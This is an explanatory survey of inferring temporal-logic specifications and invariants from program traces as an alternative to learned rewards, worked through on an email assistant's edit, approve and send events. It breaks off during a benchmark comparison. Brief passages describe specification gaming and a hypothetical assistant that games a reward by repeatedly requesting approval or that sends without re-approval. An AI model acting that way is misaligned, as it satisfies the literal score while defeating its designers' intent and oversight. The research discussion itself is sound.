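# Inferring behavioural specifications from traces as an alternative to reward learning

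## What are traces, specifications and learned rewards?

Specification mining is a set of software engineering techniques for watching a program run and working out the rules it follows. Reward learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. In reward learning, engineers fit that score to people's judgements, or to examples of someone doing the task well, instead of writing it by hand. Both techniques are for people who know roughly what they want from a system but cannot easily write it down. Mining produces yes-or-no rules in a formal language, while reward learning produces a function that returns numbers, usually a neural network. Some researchers have proposed inferring rules for AI systems where developers now fit rewards.

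### Traces and vocabularies

A trace is the recorded sequence of events or states from one run of a system. Suppose an office assistant program can edit an email draft (e), receive a person's approval (a) and send the draft (s). If it edits once, gets approval and then sends, the trace is "e a s".

Traces of real programs look similar but are longer. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus show one from a small server program. The program opens a socket (its end of a network connection), binds it to an address, listens, accepts a connection, reads, writes and closes. Each line of the trace records one call, its arguments and its return value.

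The vocabulary consists of the events and yes-or-no predicates that people use to write both traces and rules. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, treat a trace as a word in which each letter is the set of predicates true at that moment. For the assistant, every set has one member because only one thing happens at a time. Somebody has to choose the vocabulary before any learning starts, and that choice limits which rules can be written. The letter a records that an approval arrived, but not who gave it or whether that person read the draft, so no rule written in e, a and s can require a manager's approval.

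### Specifications, safety and liveness

The assistant's designers want it to send a draft only if a person has approved it since the last edit. If e stands for an edit, a for an approval and s for sending, the traces "e a s", "e e a s" and "e a e a s" obey this rule. The traces "e s" and "e a e s" break it, the second because the approval was for an earlier version.

A specification is a rule of this kind, which every trace either satisfies or violates. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the set of acceptable traces. An invariant is a specification about a program's variables, a condition that holds every time the program reaches a given point. Daikon, a tool that infers invariants, reports conditions such as "array a is sorted". If the assistant stored version numbers, its rule could also be written as an invariant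 that the approved version equals the current version whenever the sending routine starts.

Computer scientists divide specifications into safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact for infinite runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P, so the violation occurs at an identifiable point. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in P. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

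The assistant's rule is a safety property, since nothing that follows "e s" can undo the sending. But an assistant that never sends any email also satisfies the rule. As the software newsletter Computer Things puts it, a system satisfies all safety properties "if it just sits there and does nothing". The office presumably also wants a liveness property, namely that the draft eventually goes out.

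### Temporal logic on traces that end

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual formal language for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). Computer scientists first proposed LTL for concurrent programs and defined it over infinite runs. An assistant's runs end, so the table gives the meanings for finite traces.

| Operator | Meaning at a given step | Example |
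|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every step to the end | G ¬s: the assistant never sends. True of "e a", false of "e s" |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F s: the assistant sends at some point. True of "e s", false of "e a" |
| X p (next) | there is a next step, and p holds there | X a: approval comes second. True of "e a s", false of "e" |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before it | ¬s U a: approval comes, and no sending precedes it. True of "e a s", false of "e e" |
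| p W q (weak until) | either p U q, or p holds to the end | ¬s W a: no sending before approval, which may never come. True of "e a s" and of "e e" |

With U, "not s until a" combines the safety property "no sending before approval" with the liveness property "approval eventually comes". W keeps only the safety property. W is the right choice for the assistant because a person may abandon a draft without anyone having done wrong.

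The whole rule in LTL is

(¬s W a) ∧ G(e → (¬s W a)).

Under this formula, the assistant must not send before the first approval, and after every edit it must not send before a new approval. Both halves follow standard patterns in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue that translates common requirements into formulas. The formula fails on "e a e s" at the third event, an edit, because an s follows it with no a in between. It holds on "e a e a s" because an approval comes between each edit and the sending. The first half makes no difference on any of the five traces, since they all begin with an edit. It matters for the trace "s", where the assistant sends a draft nobody edited. The English sentence doesn't specify whether that is allowed, so whoever writes the formula has to decide.

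Some formulas change meaning on finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. G F p means that p recurs forever on an infinite trace, but only that p holds at the last step on a finite one. The formula G(p → F q), "q follows every p", stays useful in both settings. They also point out that "liveness" is not quite the right word for F p on a finite trace, since we can check whether p happened once the trace ends.

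An automaton expresses a specification as a finite set of states with labelled transitions, and it accepts some traces and rejects others. The assistant's rule needs three states. The automaton starts in "unapproved". Event a moves it to "approved", and event e moves it back. Event s changes nothing in "approved", but in "unapproved" it moves the automaton to "violated", which it never leaves. The automaton accepts a trace unless it ends in "violated". Every LTL formula on finite traces has an equivalent automaton, but some automata have no equivalent LTL formula. For example, a two-state automaton can check that a trace has an even number of events, and De Giacomo and Vardi note that no LTL formula can.

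### Policies and reward functions

An agent uses a policy to choose its actions. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the next action, given everything that has happened so far. Running a policy produces traces.

A reward function gives a numerical score to states, actions or whole traces, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step i by γⁱ for some γ below 1. Most reward functions are also Markovian, meaning the score at each step depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a reward function scored each of the assistant's events by itself and added the scores without discounting. The good trace "e e a s" and the bad trace "e a e s" contain the same four events, so they would get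 the same total whatever the scores were. The designer can fix this by adding one bit to the state to record whether the current draft has approval, and penalising any send while the bit is off.

A specification is a special kind of reward function. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat it as one that gives a whole trace 1 if the trace satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. In practice, a specification is a short formula with two possible values, while a learned reward is a fitted function with a continuous range of values.

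Engineers learn rewards in two main ways. In preference-based reward learning, people choose between two pieces of behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people had picked, from each of hundreds of pairs of videos, the one that looked more like a backflip. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, which are traces of someone carrying out the task as they want it done. AIhub, a site about AI research, relates it to revealed preference, the idea in economics that people's choices are evidence of what they want.

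### What each method observes

It is easy to confuse what a system does, what its designers intend and what a judge prefers when comparing two outputs. Suppose the assistant gets its approval, notices a typo, corrects it and sends the email without asking again. Its behaviour is "e a e s". Its designers intended it to get a second approval before sending. A judge who compares two finished emails without seeing the log will probably pick the one without the typo.

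Rudner and Toner similarly distinguish the *ideal* specification (what the designer wants), the *design* specification (the stand-in the designer builds into the system) and the *revealed* specification (what the system does). They use "specification" for any way of conveying an aim to a machine-learning system, not only for yes-or-no rules on traces. When the stand-in is poor, a system can satisfy it literally without doing what the designer wants, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming.

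Judged preference can also drift from intent when a judge rewards a means as if it were the goal. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them, and in a simple example even a slight mixture leads to very bad results. In the office, a judge who values approval because it catches mistakes might start scoring the request for approval itself. An assistant trained on those scores would earn higher scores by asking repeatedly.

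No method observes intent. An ordinary specification miner receives only traces, and it relies on an assumption to link them to intent, which Ammons and colleagues state as "common behavior is often correct behavior". This assumption is reasonable for a program that has passed its tests. It is much weaker for an assistant that skips the second approval in nine runs out of ten, because the miner would then return a rule that permits skipping. Some miners also receive labels from a person, who marks each whole trace as positive if the rule should accept it or negative if the rule should reject it.

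Preference-based learning uses a judge's choices as evidence of intent, assuming that the judge saw enough and chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a demonstrator's behaviour, assuming that the demonstrator was trying, with some success, to do what was wanted. Methods that infer a specification from demonstrations make much the same assumption about the demonstrator.

### Two lines of descent

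Software engineers began inferring rules for use in program verification, which uses mathematical tools to check that a program meets its specification. Programmers were reluctant to write the specifications these tools need, so in 2002 Ammons and colleagues proposed inferring them from traces, an approach they called specification mining. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, says they learned from traces rather than source code because traces of a working program contain fewer bugs and the miner can take a "vote" among them on what the program commonly does. Other researchers have since built tools that learn LTL formulas from positive and negative traces.

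The reinforcement-learning line of work starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which some AI researchers had suggested as a way to give machines human values. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) objected to that suggestion and proposed, among other things, learning an automaton for a norm instead of a reward function. Kasenberg and Scheutz then inferred LTL formulas from an agent's behaviour, drawing on both inverse reinforcement learning and specification mining. Developers of large AI systems mostly adopted reward modelling and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, traces these methods to the idea of optimising for the satisfaction of human preferences.

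### The case for inferring rules

Proponents of inferring specifications argue that learned rewards are hard to explain. Arnold and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning leaves no explicit rules or values to inspect and change when the system goes wrong. Neider and Roy describe linear temporal logic (LTL) as both mathematically precise and interpretable.

Another complaint is that rewards handle time badly. Arnold and colleagues describe a three-state world with two norms, under which the correct action in one state alternates between visits. Any reward function over those states has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and such a policy breaks the norms half the time. They grant that a richer state would fix this, much as the extra bit fixes the assistant's reward. But they reply that inverse reinforcement learning does not itself supply the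 missing history, and that an agent that stored all of it would never see the same state twice and could not generalise.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that rules compose. Joining two specifications with "and" gives a rule that requires both, whereas the behaviour favoured by the sum of two rewards depends on their relative sizes. If the assistant earned 10 points for sending and lost 8 for skipping approval, then with the approver away it would score higher by sending (2 points) than by waiting (0). They also give an example of a brittle reward, learned from demonstrations in a small grid world. It led an agent to a charging tile and kept it out of the lava, but when they removed one charging tile, the highest-scoring path under the same reward ran through the lava.

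These claims need testing. They rest on tiny worlds that their authors built to make the point. Experiments with people are needed to show whether they can read a temporal formula correctly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that yes-or-no specifications cannot encode every reward, such as "run as fast as possible". They answer that one can often recast such an aim as a yes-or-no task. For example, an agent that risks losing at every step will run as fast as it can if its task is to win the race.

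## How do software tools infer rules from program runs?

Software engineers have built three main kinds of specification miner. Daikon looks for invariants on a program's variables. Ammons and colleagues' miner learns an automaton over the calls a program makes, and template miners fill in ready-made patterns for the order of events. All three look for regularities in runs that somebody believes are mostly correct.

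### Invariants from recorded values

In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues describe how Daikon works. Daikon first instruments the program by inserting code that writes variable values to a file. This code runs at chosen program points, usually the entry and exit of each procedure and sometimes the top of each loop. Someone then runs the program on a set of test inputs. Each pass through a program point adds one sample, a list of the variables' values at that moment.

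Daikon compares the samples with a fixed list of templates. For a single number x, the templates include a constant (x = a), a small set of values and a range (a ≤ x ≤ b). For two numbers, they include orderings such as x < y and linear relations such as y = ax + b. For an array, Daikon checks whether the elements are sorted and whether they all satisfy some condition. It fills each template with every suitable combination of variables to produce candidate rules, and discards each candidate at the first sample that contradicts it. Most false candidates fail early, so the running time depends mainly on how many remain.

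Daikon also derives variables that may not appear in the program text, such as the length of an array, the sum of its elements or the number of times a procedure has run so far. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a later version with 75 kinds of invariant and 25 kinds of derived variable, to which users can add their own.

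Suppose the email assistant's sending routine has access to three variables: the draft's current version number, the version a person last approved, and the hours left before a deadline (negative if the email is late). Each of the three good traces ends with the assistant sending an email, so Daikon gets three samples of these variables at the entry to the routine.

| Trace | current | approved | hours |
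|---|---|---|---|
| e a s | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| e e a s | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| e a e a s | 2 | 2 | 1 |

After the first sample, "current = 1", "current < hours" and "approved = current" are all possible. The second sample rules out "current = 1" and "current < hours". The first two samples also fit the line hours = 8 − 5 × current, but the line gives −2 hours for the third sample, where the real value is 1, so Daikon drops it too. "Approved = current", "current is 1 or 2" and "hours is never 0" fit all three samples.

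Some surviving invariants are probably coincidences. Daikon therefore estimates the probability that each would hold if the values were random, and reports it only if this probability is below a limit that the user sets. For the invariant "never 0", suppose the values fall in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0. One random value misses 0 with probability 1 − 1/r, so s values all miss it with probability (1 − 1/r)ˢ. The hours range over the six whole numbers from −2 to 3, so the probability for three values is (5/6)³, or about 0.58. Ernst and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 in their article, and recommend a much smaller one for real use. At 0.01, Daikon would need 26 sendings without a 0 in that range before it reported the invariant.

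The same kind of calculation shows that three runs are weak evidence. If both version numbers were picked at random from 1 and 2, they would agree in all three runs with probability 1/8, so a strict test would suppress the correct invariant as well. Passing the test also doesn't mean that an invariant probably holds for all inputs. Ernst and colleagues use the probability only to decide which invariants are worth showing to a programmer.

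### Checking Daikon against known answers

Ernst and colleagues tested Daikon on programs from *The Science of Programming*, a textbook by David Gries, because it states the intended invariants of many of its programs and they could compare these with Daikon's output. Daikon recovered every formally stated invariant in the two chapters they tried. They ran one program, which adds up the n elements of an array, on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements each. Daikon reported that the result equals the sum of the array. It also reported that n equals the array's length, a condition that the program needs and that Gries had left out.

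But Daikon also reported that n lies between 7 and 13, which was true only of the test arrays. When the researchers drew the lengths and values from a more spread-out distribution, this invariant disappeared and the output was almost exactly Gries's list. The programs were all very short, and the researchers call the exercise a good initial test rather than a conclusive one.

Two programmers used Daikon's output while adding a feature to an undocumented 563-line C program. They believed that a certain loop always ran at least once, but one of Daikon's invariants allowed for a case in which it did not, so they looked up the runs responsible. In those runs the program had overrun a 100-element array, a bug that had apparently gone unnoticed despite a suite of 5,542 tests. The invariant helped because it accurately described the faulty program's behaviour, though it was too weak as a statement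 of what the program should do.

Nimmer and Ernst, in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, measured Daikon's accuracy on eleven Java programs in 2002. They passed its invariants to ESC/Java, a static checker, which is a tool that reasons about source code without running it. Their goal was a set of invariants that ESC/Java could verify and that would let it rule out run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. They counted how far Daikon's output was from such a set:

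- ESC/Java verified 530 of the reported invariants.
- It failed to verify another 24, so the precision (the share of reported invariants that it verified) was 530/554, or 0.96.
- It needed 55 more that Daikon had not reported, so the recall (the share of needed invariants that Daikon found) was 530/585, or 0.91.

Results were worse for some programs, with precision falling to 0.76 for a program that stores ranges of street numbers and recall falling to 0.76 for a queue.

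This test favoured Daikon in some ways. The largest program had 1,031 lines of code, and Nimmer and Ernst added tests where the existing suites exercised the programs too little. Many sets of invariants would have satisfied ESC/Java, and the researchers scored Daikon against the set that needed the fewest changes to its output. But most of the 24 failures were true statements that ESC/Java could not prove.

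The choice of tests greatly affected the rules Daikon inferred. The original tests for dividing polynomials used many positive coefficients, but every negative coefficient had a numerator of −1, and Daikon reported this pattern as a rule. Tests of a whole system generally produced better invariants than tests of single procedures, which make few calls and focus on unusual inputs.

Accuracy in this study means agreement with the code. Nimmer and Ernst note that no checker can assess how well a specification reflects what the programmer intended. For example, in Java's Vector class, which stores a list of items, the procedure for converting the list to text failed if any item was null (empty). The researchers' tests covered all the code but missed this bug. They found it after Daikon reported that the items were never null when the procedure started. Accepting that invariant as a specification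 would have turned the bug into a requirement on the procedure's users.

### Automata from sequences of calls

Rules about the order of events, such as "open a connection before reading from it", need a different method. Ammons and colleagues infer these rules as automata.

Their socket server shows why raw traces are hard to learn from. The server listens on socket 7 and gets a new socket for each client, numbered 8 and then 10 in the trace. The calls for one client are unrelated to those for the other, and the socket numbers are arbitrary. The miner therefore cuts each trace into "scenarios", small groups of calls that pass values to one another. The user names a type of call to start from, such as "accept". For each such call, the miner gathers the earlier calls it depends on and the later calls that depend on it. It then replaces the socket numbers with standard names so that the two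 clients' scenarios look alike. An expert must specify beforehand which arguments and return values can change a socket's state.

The resulting automaton describes the correct protocol, which ends by closing the listening socket. The server has a bug that makes it return without closing the socket under one condition. If that condition is rare, the recorded traces may all be correct, and the automaton will still require the final close. A verification tool can then compare the automaton with every path through the source code and find the bug, even if no test ever triggered it.

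When the training traces contain bugs, the miner relies on the bugs being rare. It learns a probabilistic automaton, which has a frequency on each transition, calculates how likely a run is to use each transition at least once, and deletes the unlikely ones. Raw counts would be misleading because a start-up call that happens once in every run would look rare next to a loop that may repeat thousands of times.

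Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system. The X11 conventions require a program that claims the "selection" (the mechanism behind cut and paste) to pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. The miner could not find this rule from all the programs' traces together, because there were few traces and several broke the rule.

An expert then approved a specification mined from one program, and the researchers checked the other programs' traces against it one at a time. When a trace failed, the expert either rejected it as a violation or added it to the training set, from which the miner produced a more general specification. The expert also had to prune the rare transitions by hand, since the training set was too small for the automatic step. The final automaton had six states and closely matched the written rule. The process exposed two bugs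 and three harmless violations, and it spared the expert from inspecting 4 of the 16 traces. Assuming that common behaviour is correct was not enough here, and the method also needed a person's judgement.

The same problem of tangled traces arises with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and handle many users at once. *Specification Mining for Smart Contracts with Trace Slicing and Predicate Abstraction* (2025) mines automata over function calls from past transactions and adds invariants inferred statistically from the same records, combining the two approaches described so far.

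### Merging states on the assistant's traces

Ammons and colleagues' automaton learner is a variation on k-tails, a 1972 algorithm that generalises by merging states. It's simple enough to run by hand on the assistant's three good traces, "e a s", "e e a s" and "e a e a s".

The algorithm starts by building a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for every distinct beginning of a trace. The three traces have ten distinct beginnings, counting the empty one, so the tree has ten states. It accepts only the three recorded traces.

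A tail of a state is a sequence of events that leads from that state to the end of a recorded trace. The algorithm next lists each state's tails of at most k events and merges the states whose lists are the same. The table shows the result for k = 2.

| States of the prefix tree | Tails of at most two events | Merged state |
|---|---|---|
| the empty beginning | none | start |
| e; e e; e a e | a s | unapproved |
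| e a; e e a; e a e a | s | approved |
| e a s; e e a s; e a e a s | the empty tail | sent |

Each merged state keeps all the transitions of its members. In the prefix tree, event e leads from "e" to "e e". Both are now part of "unapproved", so that state gets a loop allowing any number of edits. Event e also leads from "e a" to "e a e", so an edit moves the automaton from "approved" back to "unapproved".

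The new automaton accepts "e e e a s", which nobody recorded. It rejects the bad traces "e s" and "e a e s", although the algorithm's input included no bad traces.

This success depends on k. With k = 0, the algorithm merges every state except the ends of the traces, and the automaton accepts "e s". With k = 3, it merges too little, and the automaton accepts only the original three traces. Even with k = 2, the automaton is stricter than the intended rule. It rejects "e a", where a person approves a draft and then abandons it, and "e a a s", where someone approves the same draft twice. Ammons and colleagues' version is less rigid because it compares how likely two states are to generate the same short sequences.

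### Templates for the order of events

Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of traces is computationally hard, and someone usually has to choose the relevant events first. Instead of learning an automaton, template miners search the whole log for small patterns.

The tool in Gabel and Su's *Javert* looks for two small patterns. In (ab)\*, events a and b strictly alternate. In (ab\*c)\*, event a comes first, any number of b's follow, and c ends the cycle. Each pattern ignores all other events in the trace. The tool then combines these patterns into larger ones. For example, it infers from "open, any number of reads, close" and "open, any number of seeks, close" that reads and seeks may both occur between opening and closing. If "connect" also alternates with both "open" and "close", the tool puts "connect" at the front of the cycle.

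Gabel and Su ran Javert on traces from seven Java projects and got 157 rules that involved at least four kinds of event. They counted a rule as real if they could trace it to calls in the source code that passed data to one another, and 70 rules qualified. In the three programs with graphical interfaces, most of the false rules came from code that sets up the interface, which tends to make its calls in a consistent order even though that order isn't required.

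Javert would miss the assistant's rule because neither of its two patterns fits all three good traces, whichever events are chosen. Edits repeat before the approval in "e e a s", and approvals repeat before the sending in "e a e a s".

Other miners allow a much wider range of patterns. The literature on mining LTL formulas is large, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* started from a pool of over 3,000 papers. *General LTL Specification Mining*, by Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, presents Texada, which lets the user write any LTL formula with variables in place of events. Texada substitutes every combination of events for the variables and returns the formulas that hold on all the traces. The paper's example applies the template G(x → X F y), "x is always followed by y", to a log of login attempts with four kinds of event, which gives twelve formulas. Only one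 of them, that a guest login is always followed by an authorisation, holds on every trace.

For the assistant, a suitable template is G(x → (¬y W z)), which means "after x, no y until z". Substituting the three events gives six formulas, three of which hold on the good traces. One is G(e → (¬s W a)), the main part of the intended rule. The other two concern what may happen after a sending, and they hold only because the traces end there. Texada can therefore recover the rule from three traces, but only if the user already knows the rule's form.

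Lemieux and Beschastnikh acknowledge this limitation in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*. Texada comes with 67 ready-made templates, but they say it was useful in their two case studies because they knew quite precisely which correct rules they were looking for. In one study, they examined how a program used a stack, a data structure in which "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the latest one. They tested whether a push always comes before the first pop and found instead that a pop came before every push. They then tried the template "x is always immediately followed by y" and found that a check for an empty stack directly followed every pop, which suggested that the program guards against popping an empty stack. Each result led them to the next question, so the process was more like querying a database than receiving a finished specification.

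### Support and confidence

Real logs contain mistakes, and a miner that insists on perfect agreement will lose a good rule after a single violation. Many miners therefore score how well each rule fits. Lemieux and Beschastnikh define three quantities:

- Support potential is the number of points in the log at which the rule could fail.
- Support is the number of those points at which it does not fail.
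- Confidence is support divided by support potential.

The rule "every approval is later followed by a sending" could fail at each approval. The three good traces contain four approvals, and a sending follows each one, so the rule's confidence is 4/4. The next table shows scores for three rules on the good traces alone, and then with the two bad traces "e s" and "e a e s" added to the log.

| Rule | Confidence on the good traces | Confidence on all five traces |
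|---|---|---|
| After an edit, no sending until an approval | 5/5 | 6/8 |
| Every approval is later followed by a sending | 4/4 | 5/5 |
| Every approval is later followed by an edit | 1/4 | 2/5 |

On the mixed log, the intended rule scores 0.75. The rule that every approved draft is later sent scores 1, although people may choose to abandon approved drafts. With a threshold of 0.8, the miner would report the accidental rule and discard the intended one. Confidence measures how regularly the assistant does something, so it tends to be higher for habits than for requirements that the assistant sometimes breaks.

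The scores are also harder to define for LTL than this example suggests. Lemieux and colleagues first considered counting every point at which the formula inside G is true. But "if p, then q later" is true wherever p does not happen, so a trace with neither p nor q would support the rule at every step. Counting only the points where the rule could fail solves this problem for "always followed by", but Texada only approximates that count for other templates. Users can also tell Texada to hide rules that hold only because their events never occur.

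### Rules that hold by accident

The assistant's three good traces obey many rules besides the intended one:

- There are at most two edits.
- The first event is an edit.
- The last event is a sending.
- There is exactly one sending.
- Two approvals never occur in a row.
- The whole run has between three and five events.

How a miner generalises determines which of these rules it reports. The k-tails automaton with k = 2 drops the limits on edits and total length because merging states created a loop, but it keeps the other four rules. Daikon can count how often a procedure has run, so it could test "at most two edits" as a range and would rely on its chance test to suppress it. Texada would report an accidental rule only if the user supplied a template that fits it.

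More good traces would eliminate some of these rules. For instance, a run with three edits would refute the limit of two. But "exactly one sending" could hold in thousands of runs, and the office might well want to keep that rule to avoid sending people the same email twice. The traces would look the same whether the office requires a single sending or has just never needed a second one.

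## How are temporal formulas learned from good and bad examples?

Template miners return only rules whose form the user has supplied. Other tools search LTL formulas of any form and use bad traces as well as good ones to narrow the choice. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) described what they believe was the first learner for unrestricted LTL.

The learner receives a finite set of positive traces and a finite set of negative traces, with no trace in both. A formula is consistent if every positive trace satisfies it and every negative trace violates it. The learner must find a consistent formula with the fewest distinct subformulas. This is called passive learning because the learner can't request more examples.

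The email assistant's positive traces are "e a s", "e e a s" and "e a e a s", and its negative traces are "e s" and "e a e s".

### Why size must be limited

Without a limit on size the problem is trivial, because a formula that lists the differences between the examples always exists. The trace "e a s" differs from "e s" at the second event and from "e a e s" at the third, so X a ∧ X X s separates it from both. For "e e a s", the second event is enough, which gives X e. For "e a e a s", the second and fourth events give X a ∧ X X X a. Joining the three descriptions with "or" (∨) produces

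(X a ∧ X X s) ∨ X e ∨ (X a ∧ X X X a).

This formula classifies all five traces correctly but is useless as a rule. It accepts "e e s", where nobody approved anything, because the second event is an edit. It rejects "e a a s", where a person approved the draft twice. Neider and Gavran call this overfitting. They look for the smallest formula partly to avoid overfitting and partly because they expect people to find short formulas easier to read. Experiments described later test that expectation.

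### Turning the search into a satisfiability problem

Neider and Gavran's program looks for a consistent LTL formula of size n = 1, then 2, 3 and so on. For each n, it writes a propositional formula Φₙ, which consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". Φₙ is satisfiable (some choice of values makes it true) exactly when a consistent LTL formula of size n exists. The program uses a SAT solver to search for such values. If the solver finds none, the program moves on to n + 1. Otherwise, the program uses the values to construct a smallest consistent formula.

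The variables describe an unknown formula as n numbered nodes, one for each subformula:

- x(i, λ) is true if node i carries the label λ, which is an event or an operator.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right operand of node i.
- y(i, t), which exists separately for each trace, is true if the subformula at node i holds at step t.

Some constraints in Φₙ ensure that these values describe a well-formed formula. Each node has exactly one label, operands have lower numbers than the node that uses them, and node 1 is an event. Other constraints encode what the operators mean. If node i has the label X and the operand j, then y(i, t) must equal y(j, t + 1). If node i has the label U and the operands j and k, then y(i, t) is true exactly when y(k, t′) is true for some t′ ≥ t and y(j, s) is true for every s with t ≤ s < t′. Since node n represents the whole formula, y(n,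 1) must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative one. Neider and Gavran present the method for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, but it also works for finite traces.

On the assistant's traces, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ have no solution. The formula F a comes close, but it accepts the bad trace "e a e s". At n = 4, one solution encodes (F a) U s, which means that a send eventually happens and that, at every step before it, an approval is happening or still to come. The table shows the values of y for "e a e s", with 1 for true.

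| Node | Subformula | e | a | e | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | F a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (F a) U s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row starts with 0, so the formula rejects the trace. For "e a s", the last row is 1 1 1, so the formula accepts it.

Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 samples that they generated from common LTL patterns. Each trace had ten steps, and the samples ranged from 50 to 5,000 steps in total. Beyond about 2,000 steps, or 200 traces, the solver often ran out of time. They therefore built a second learner, which finds formulas for small subsets of the traces and combines them in a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. In its best configuration, it finished all 192 samples in an average of 21 seconds each. Unlike the first learner, it doesn't guarantee the smallest formula. Its results were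 on average 1.41 times as large as the first learner's, although about 70% were the same size.

The SAT method was also used to explain a fault in a protocol that lets several computers elect a leader. In some runs, the computers ended up committed to different leaders. From 20 faulty and 20 normal runs, the program learned a formula meaning that computer 1 committed to a leader before it received a message from computer 2. This was exactly the difference between the two groups, though setting up the experiment took considerable manual work. A shortest formula works well here because the engineers only wanted to know what set the faulty runs apart, but a specification has to cover everything the designers require, including requirements that don't distinguish the good examples from the bad ones.

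### The smallest formula is not the assistant's rule

Several short formulas fit the assistant's five traces. One is G(e → F a), "every edit is eventually followed by an approval". It fits because an approval follows the last edit in every good trace, while only a sending follows it in the bad ones. Another is (F a) U s, which requires a sending, with an approval happening or still to come at every step before it. The good traces satisfy this because an approval comes directly before the sending, and the bad traces violate it at the last edit. The intended rule, (¬s W a) ∧ G(e → (¬s W a)), fits because it forbids a sending that follows an edit with no approval in between, which is how both bad traces end.

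The next table gives the number of distinct subformulas in each formula and shows whether each of three new traces satisfies it. The intended rule has eight distinct subformulas: s, ¬s, a, ¬s W a, e, e → (¬s W a), the formula beginning with G, and the whole rule. The subformula ¬s W a appears twice in the rule but is counted once.

| Formula | Size | "e s a" | "e e s" | "e a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
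| (F a) U s | 4 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| G(e → F a) | 5 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| G(X s → a) | 5 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| (¬s W a) ∧ G(e → (¬s W a)) | 8 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The list of differences | 13 | rejects | accepts | rejects |

In "e s a" the assistant sends the draft and gets approval afterwards. Both (F a) U s and G(e → F a) allow this, because they require approval but don't require it to come before sending. The five examples don't rule out either formula, because none of them contains a late approval. The smallest formula, (F a) U s, also rejects the abandoned draft "e a".

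Labelling "e s a" as bad rules out both formulas, but five subformulas are still enough to separate the good traces from the bad, as in G(X s → a). This formula means that whenever the next event is a sending, the current event is an approval. If e, a and s are the only events, it differs from the intended rule only on traces that begin with a sending or contain two sendings in a row. If the vocabulary also included saving the draft, G(X s → a) would wrongly reject a run in which the assistant saved the draft between the approval and the sending.

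One well-chosen bad trace therefore helps a great deal, but somebody has to think of it. Neider and Gavran's program can list more consistent formulas after the first, which at least lets a person compare them. Other methods, described in a later section, choose informative traces and ask a person to label them.

### Faster search

Learning LTL formulas from examples is NP-complete, even for some restricted fragments of the logic, so nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient in every case. Recent tools are fast because they search formulas directly instead of passing the problem to a general solver. Scarlet, introduced in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), searches for ordered patterns such as "q, and later r" and combines them with "and" and "or". It returns a first answer quickly, then keeps searching for smaller ones.

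An algorithm by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger enumerates formulas from the smallest up, using a graphics processor (GPU) to handle many at once. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. For each formula, the algorithm stores a row of bits for every trace, showing the steps at which the formula holds, as in the table for "e a e s" above. To compute X a from a, it shifts the row one place to the left, from 0100 to 1000, which a processor does almost instantly. When two formulas have the same bits on every trace, the algorithm keeps only one.

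That last step is harmless if the goal is to find any consistent formula, but it can discard the right one. On all five of the assistant's traces, G(e → F a) and G(e → (¬s W a)) have the same bits at every step. The algorithm reaches the shorter formula first, so it drops the longer one, which is the main part of the intended rule.

Bathie and colleagues' tool, Bolt, enumerates formulas in this way up to about size 8 and then combines them using only "and" and "or". For this second step, it needs only one bit per trace for each formula, showing whether the formula accepts the whole trace. Bolt can therefore build much larger formulas, though it may miss the smallest one that fits the examples.

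They compared the tools on a collection of over 15,000 learning tasks, with traces of 16 to 64 steps and a limit of 60 seconds per task:

- Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 tasks and Scarlet solved 11,468. On the tasks each tool finished, Bolt took 2.05 seconds on average and Scarlet 4.21.
- The GPU algorithm cannot handle traces of 64 steps or more. On the 11,038 shorter tasks, it solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259.

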